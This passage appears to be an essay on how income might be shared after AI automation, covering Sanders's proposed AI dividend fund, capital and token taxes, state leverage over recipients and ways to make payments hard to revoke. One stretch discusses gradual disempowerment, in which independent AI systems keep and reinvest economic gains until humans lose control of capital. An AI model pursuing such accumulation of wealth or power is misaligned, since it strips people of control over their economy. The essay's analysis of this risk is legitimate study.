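| 10 per cent | $1,020 | $2,650 | $6,860 |
| 25 per cent | $1,020 | $9,500 | $88,500 |

The American poverty line for a person living alone is about $16,000 a year. The payment would pass that line in a little over 12 years at 25 per cent growth, in 29 years at 10 per cent, and in almost 140 years at 2 per cent. The 2 per cent rate is the closest to past experience, because American shares have returned roughly 7 per cent a year after inflation, and a fund that pays out 5 per cent a year would grow by only the other 2.

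Even the fastest growth might not raise the dividend enough before wages collapse. In Korinek and Suh's "aggressive AGI" scenario, wages collapse after about three years, when the dividend would have reached only about $2,000. A government could fill the gap with borrowing or other taxes.

The fund could not sell shares, so its money would have to come from dividends. Half of the dividends would go to the other investors, who would own the other half of the shares, so the companies would have to pay out $700 billion a year in total, more than four times Aramco's profit in 2022. Sanders acknowledged that many AI companies are not profitable.

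People outside the United States would get nothing. A call-centre worker in Manila could lose her job to an American AI system and have no claim on its profits. If the fund paid everyone in the world, the same $350 billion would come to about $43 each.

### Taxing whatever stays scarce

After full automation, a public fund or a tax has to collect from whoever earns the money, and that might not be the companies that make AI models. Growiec, Prettner and Szkróbka (2026), in *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI*, assume that production needs both physical capital, including computers and robots, and thinking, which either people or AI can supply. Once AI can do all the essential thinking, companies can copy the software onto any suitable machine, so machines become the scarce ingredient. Their share of income tends towards 100 per cent, while the shares of human labour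 and AI software tend towards zero.

A "token tax" on the use of AI models could therefore raise plenty of money early on and very little later. Sanders's fund might have the same problem if the bill's definition of an AI company left out the owners of data centres and robots. Growiec and colleagues conclude that giving everyone a share of capital would keep working, as would taxing capital income and paying out the proceeds equally.

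The second policy is easy to write down for a fully automated economy. If the government taxes capital income at a rate t and divides the revenue equally, each person's income is

(1 − t) × own capital income + t × average capital income.

Someone who owns nothing receives t times the average income, where t is the tax rate. At a tax rate of 30 per cent, that person gets 30 per cent of the average, however rich the country becomes.

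This holds only if the payment keeps pace with capital income, and Growiec and colleagues predict that owners would lobby for slower increases. Suppose capital income grows by 10 per cent a year and the payment by 7 per cent. After 25 years the payment would be more than five times as large, but recipients' income would have fallen from 30 to 15 per cent of the average. Perhaps few would protest, since they would still be getting richer every year.

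Owners could also move their capital abroad. To limit this, countries could agree on a common tax, or base each company's contribution on its sales within the country. Land cannot be moved, so it could be taxed instead, but natural resources currently account for less than 5 per cent of income. Governments could also auction permits to build robots and computing capacity and pay the revenue to citizens. This would be harder to evade because companies would pay before they built anything. All these results assume that AI systems have not taken over the economy for themselves. If they had, tax policy would be irrelevant.

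### Would people keep the capital?

In *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, Davidson begins his case against gradual disempowerment by arguing that if AI systems earn no wages, all income goes to the owners of capital, who are people. If they do earn wages, he argues, companies can quickly build more computers, and competition among the systems may push their pay down to the cost of running them. If they still earn more than that, governments can tax the surplus at over 50 per cent and give the revenue to people.

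He adds that this applies to "a small fraction of" humanity. Ownership is already very unequal. Growiec and colleagues cite Gini coefficients of 0.42 for American incomes before redistribution and more than 0.9 for holdings of listed shares, on a scale where 0 means everyone has the same and 1 means one person has everything. Davidson's argument, if it is right, shows that humanity as a whole would stay rich, but not that a tenant with no savings would share in that wealth.

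Beren Millidge (2024), in *Capital Ownership Will Not Prevent Human Disempowerment*, doubts that even capital owners would keep control. He compares them with the landed aristocracy before the Industrial Revolution. Aristocrats owned most of the capital and ran the government. Industry needed huge investments, so they should have been able to buy the new economy as it grew, but within 100 to 200 years they were minor players at best.

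Part of the reason was that the new wealth came from factories and railways, and mostly from new businesses. Many of these funded their growth from profits, without outside money. An investor with a share in every established business would have missed most of the growth. A modern index fund, which buys a little of every large listed company, has the same weakness because it holds few start-ups. Owners also could not tell what a new venture would be worth, so they could not set a price that captured all the gains. Millidge expects independent AI systems to keep and reinvest some of the gains for the same reason.

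Small losses of this kind add up. If people lose 1 per cent of their share of all capital in each round of growth, their share after n rounds is

0.99ⁿ.

That is 90 per cent after 10 rounds and 37 per cent after 100. If the economy doubles each round, people are also 926 times as rich after the first ten. Millidge accepts this and thinks people would probably live far better than they do now while their relative power shrank. He also expects their political power to outlast their economic power, and the whole process to take decades or centuries.

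The comparison with aristocrats is imperfect because the people who overtook them could legally own factories. AI systems cannot own anything today, so they could build up wealth only if the law changed or nobody enforced it. Davidson sees no reason for competition to bring that about, since an owner can let an AI system invest unsupervised and still keep the profits. Millidge also sees little economic incentive to build AI systems that exist independently of people, and he proposes preventing them. The two disagree less about economics than about whether such systems will appear anyway.

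Aristocrats' fortunes also varied. A comment on the LessWrong copy of *Capital ownership will not prevent human disempowerment* points out that they were individuals with separate interests and that some became successful industrialists. The 80,000 Hours interview with Duvenaud includes the claim that aristocrats as a group ended up slightly poorer in absolute terms. Location seems to have mattered a great deal. The Grosvenor family, which acquired the land under Mayfair in 1677, is still among the richest in Britain. Land that an automated economy needed might be a safer holding than shares in today's leading companies.

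Legal ownership may also bring little control. *How to Count AIs* (Arbel, Goldstein and Salib, 2026) proposes a new kind of company that AI systems would run but identifiable people would have to own. This rule would, at least formally, prevent the leak that Millidge describes. But Arbel and colleagues expect each company's goals to match those of its senior AI managers. Its owners could collect dividends for years without knowing enough about the business to direct it sensibly.

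### Who gets to invest

A more immediate obstacle for ordinary savers is legal access to shares. In early 2025, most Americans and Canadians could not legally buy shares in privately owned companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic, even with good advice from an AI system. The same rules kept AI systems out, so this objection explains why a few human insiders would get richer but gives no reason to think that AI would own the economy. Cameron (2026), in *Silicon Valley Socialism*, reported in October that both companies were getting closer to selling shares to the public, at valuations in the trillions. Small investors could then buy in, but only after private investors had made the early gains.

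Saving is also harder for people who have little. Someone with $20,000 and no wage has to spend the returns on food, while someone with $20 million can reinvest nearly all of them. The rich may also earn higher returns. In *Capital in the 22nd Century*, Trammell discusses the argument that larger funds can hire better managers and choose from more investments. If the economy grows by 12 per cent a year for 30 years, a saver who reinvests everything at 10 per cent ends up with 58 per cent of her original share of the economy. At 15 per cent, her share would more than double. Two people who start with similar savings could end up in different classes even if neither makes a mistake.

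Those classes might be permanent. Today a poor person with a valuable skill can earn a fortune, but full automation would rule that out. Astral Codex Ten's *It's Still Easier To Imagine The End Of The World* describes a future in which the distribution of wealth stays roughly fixed after AI transforms the economy, so people who began with no capital remain poor relative to the rest forever.

### The leverage of a state that pays everyone

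Public payments would protect people without capital, but Kulveit and colleagues object that the payments would also give the state leverage over everyone who depended on them. A worker who falls out with an employer can look for another one, but a person whose only income comes from the government has no one else to turn to. Private owners also depend on the state, and full automation would make losing their savings more serious, because people who lose their savings today can go back to work.

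A government could use this leverage against everyone by cutting the payment, as Alaska did, or against particular people. In February 2022 the Canadian government used emergency powers to have banks freeze more than 200 accounts linked to protests in Ottawa. A federal court ruled long after the protests ended that the government's use of those powers had been unreasonable. Most of the protesters could earn a living once the freeze ended, but people with no other income could hold out for much less time.

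A government that abused its position could still be voted out, but it would have fewer other reasons to treat voters well. Astral Codex Ten argues that democracies redistribute partly out of geopolitical self-interest, since national power depends on a strong economy, and full automation would weaken that motive. *By default capital will matter more than ever after AGI* warns of a permanent ruling caste even if everyone is comfortable.

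Sanders's bill is meant to preserve influence as well as income. The fund would hold voting shares, and a seven-member board could block decisions that hurt the public, including ones that would cause widespread job loss. But the president would nominate the board and the Senate would confirm it, so citizens would have only indirect control over seven people with a great deal of power. The Washington Examiner's *Sanders AI plan would create seven-member commission with vast influence over economy* makes that objection in its title. If a president wanted to use AI against opponents, the fund could further concentrate power.

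The board would also have conflicting duties. If it stopped a company from replacing workers, it might reduce the dividends that fund payments to every American. The larger those payments grew, the more voters would lose from any restriction on AI. Companies may see an advantage in that public stake. Zuckerman (2026) suggests in *Should Trump set up an AI sovereign wealth fund?* that OpenAI and Anthropic may want the government as a shareholder to insure them against regulation, Chinese competition and their own trouble making a profit. Sanders's bill would at least forbid the fund to bail them out. Norway handles a similar conflict over oil fairly well, but it already had strong institutions when the oil money arrived.

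### Making a payment hard to revoke

Shares held in each person's own name would be harder to take away than a government benefit. The US Supreme Court ruled in 1960 that workers have no property right to future Social Security payments, so Congress can reduce them by ordinary law. But the constitution would require the government to compensate people if it seized their shares. The US already has a small scheme of this kind. Under a 2025 law, American children born from 2025 to 2028 can each receive $1,000 in an account that tracks an index of American shares. At a return of 7 per cent after inflation, the $1,000 would grow to about $3,400 by the time the child turned 18.

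A person would need $320,000 in capital to draw $16,000 a year at a payout rate of 5 per cent. Giving every American that much would take about $110 trillion, more than half of the country's household wealth. Such holdings could therefore replace wages only if the economy grew enormously first or the government took a great deal from existing owners.

Individual shares also protect people only while they keep them. Russia gave its citizens vouchers for shares in state companies in 1992, and many people who needed cash sold theirs for very little. Growiec and colleagues therefore argue that nobody should be able to transfer or accumulate universal holdings. That rule would prevent such sales, but it would also make a share more like a state benefit, especially if officials cast the votes that come with it. Citizens could instead choose among competing trustees to vote on their behalf, and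 switch if dissatisfied. The economist John Roemer described a related system of coupons and mutual funds in 1994.

A constitution could guarantee the payment itself, which Alaska's does not. The guarantee would need to specify a share of capital income, because growth would soon make a fixed sum trivial. It would also help if the money went out automatically unless the legislature voted to stop it. Sanders's bill seems weaker here because it authorises yearly appropriations, which a future Congress could decline to make. If the law gave everyone the same amount without conditions, officials would have no legal way to punish one person by withholding it.

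People could reduce their dependence on a single payer by combining several sources of income, such as a national dividend, shares in their own accounts and a local fund that owns land or power stations. A government could still take all of this income away if it controlled the courts and an automated police force. Legal protections make doing so politically riskier, but that risk depends on people being able to make trouble for whoever tries.

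One reason to set up the accounts and guarantees early is that workers who can still strike have much more power to demand a share of the capital, and a say in how the companies use it, than people who already live on the payments.
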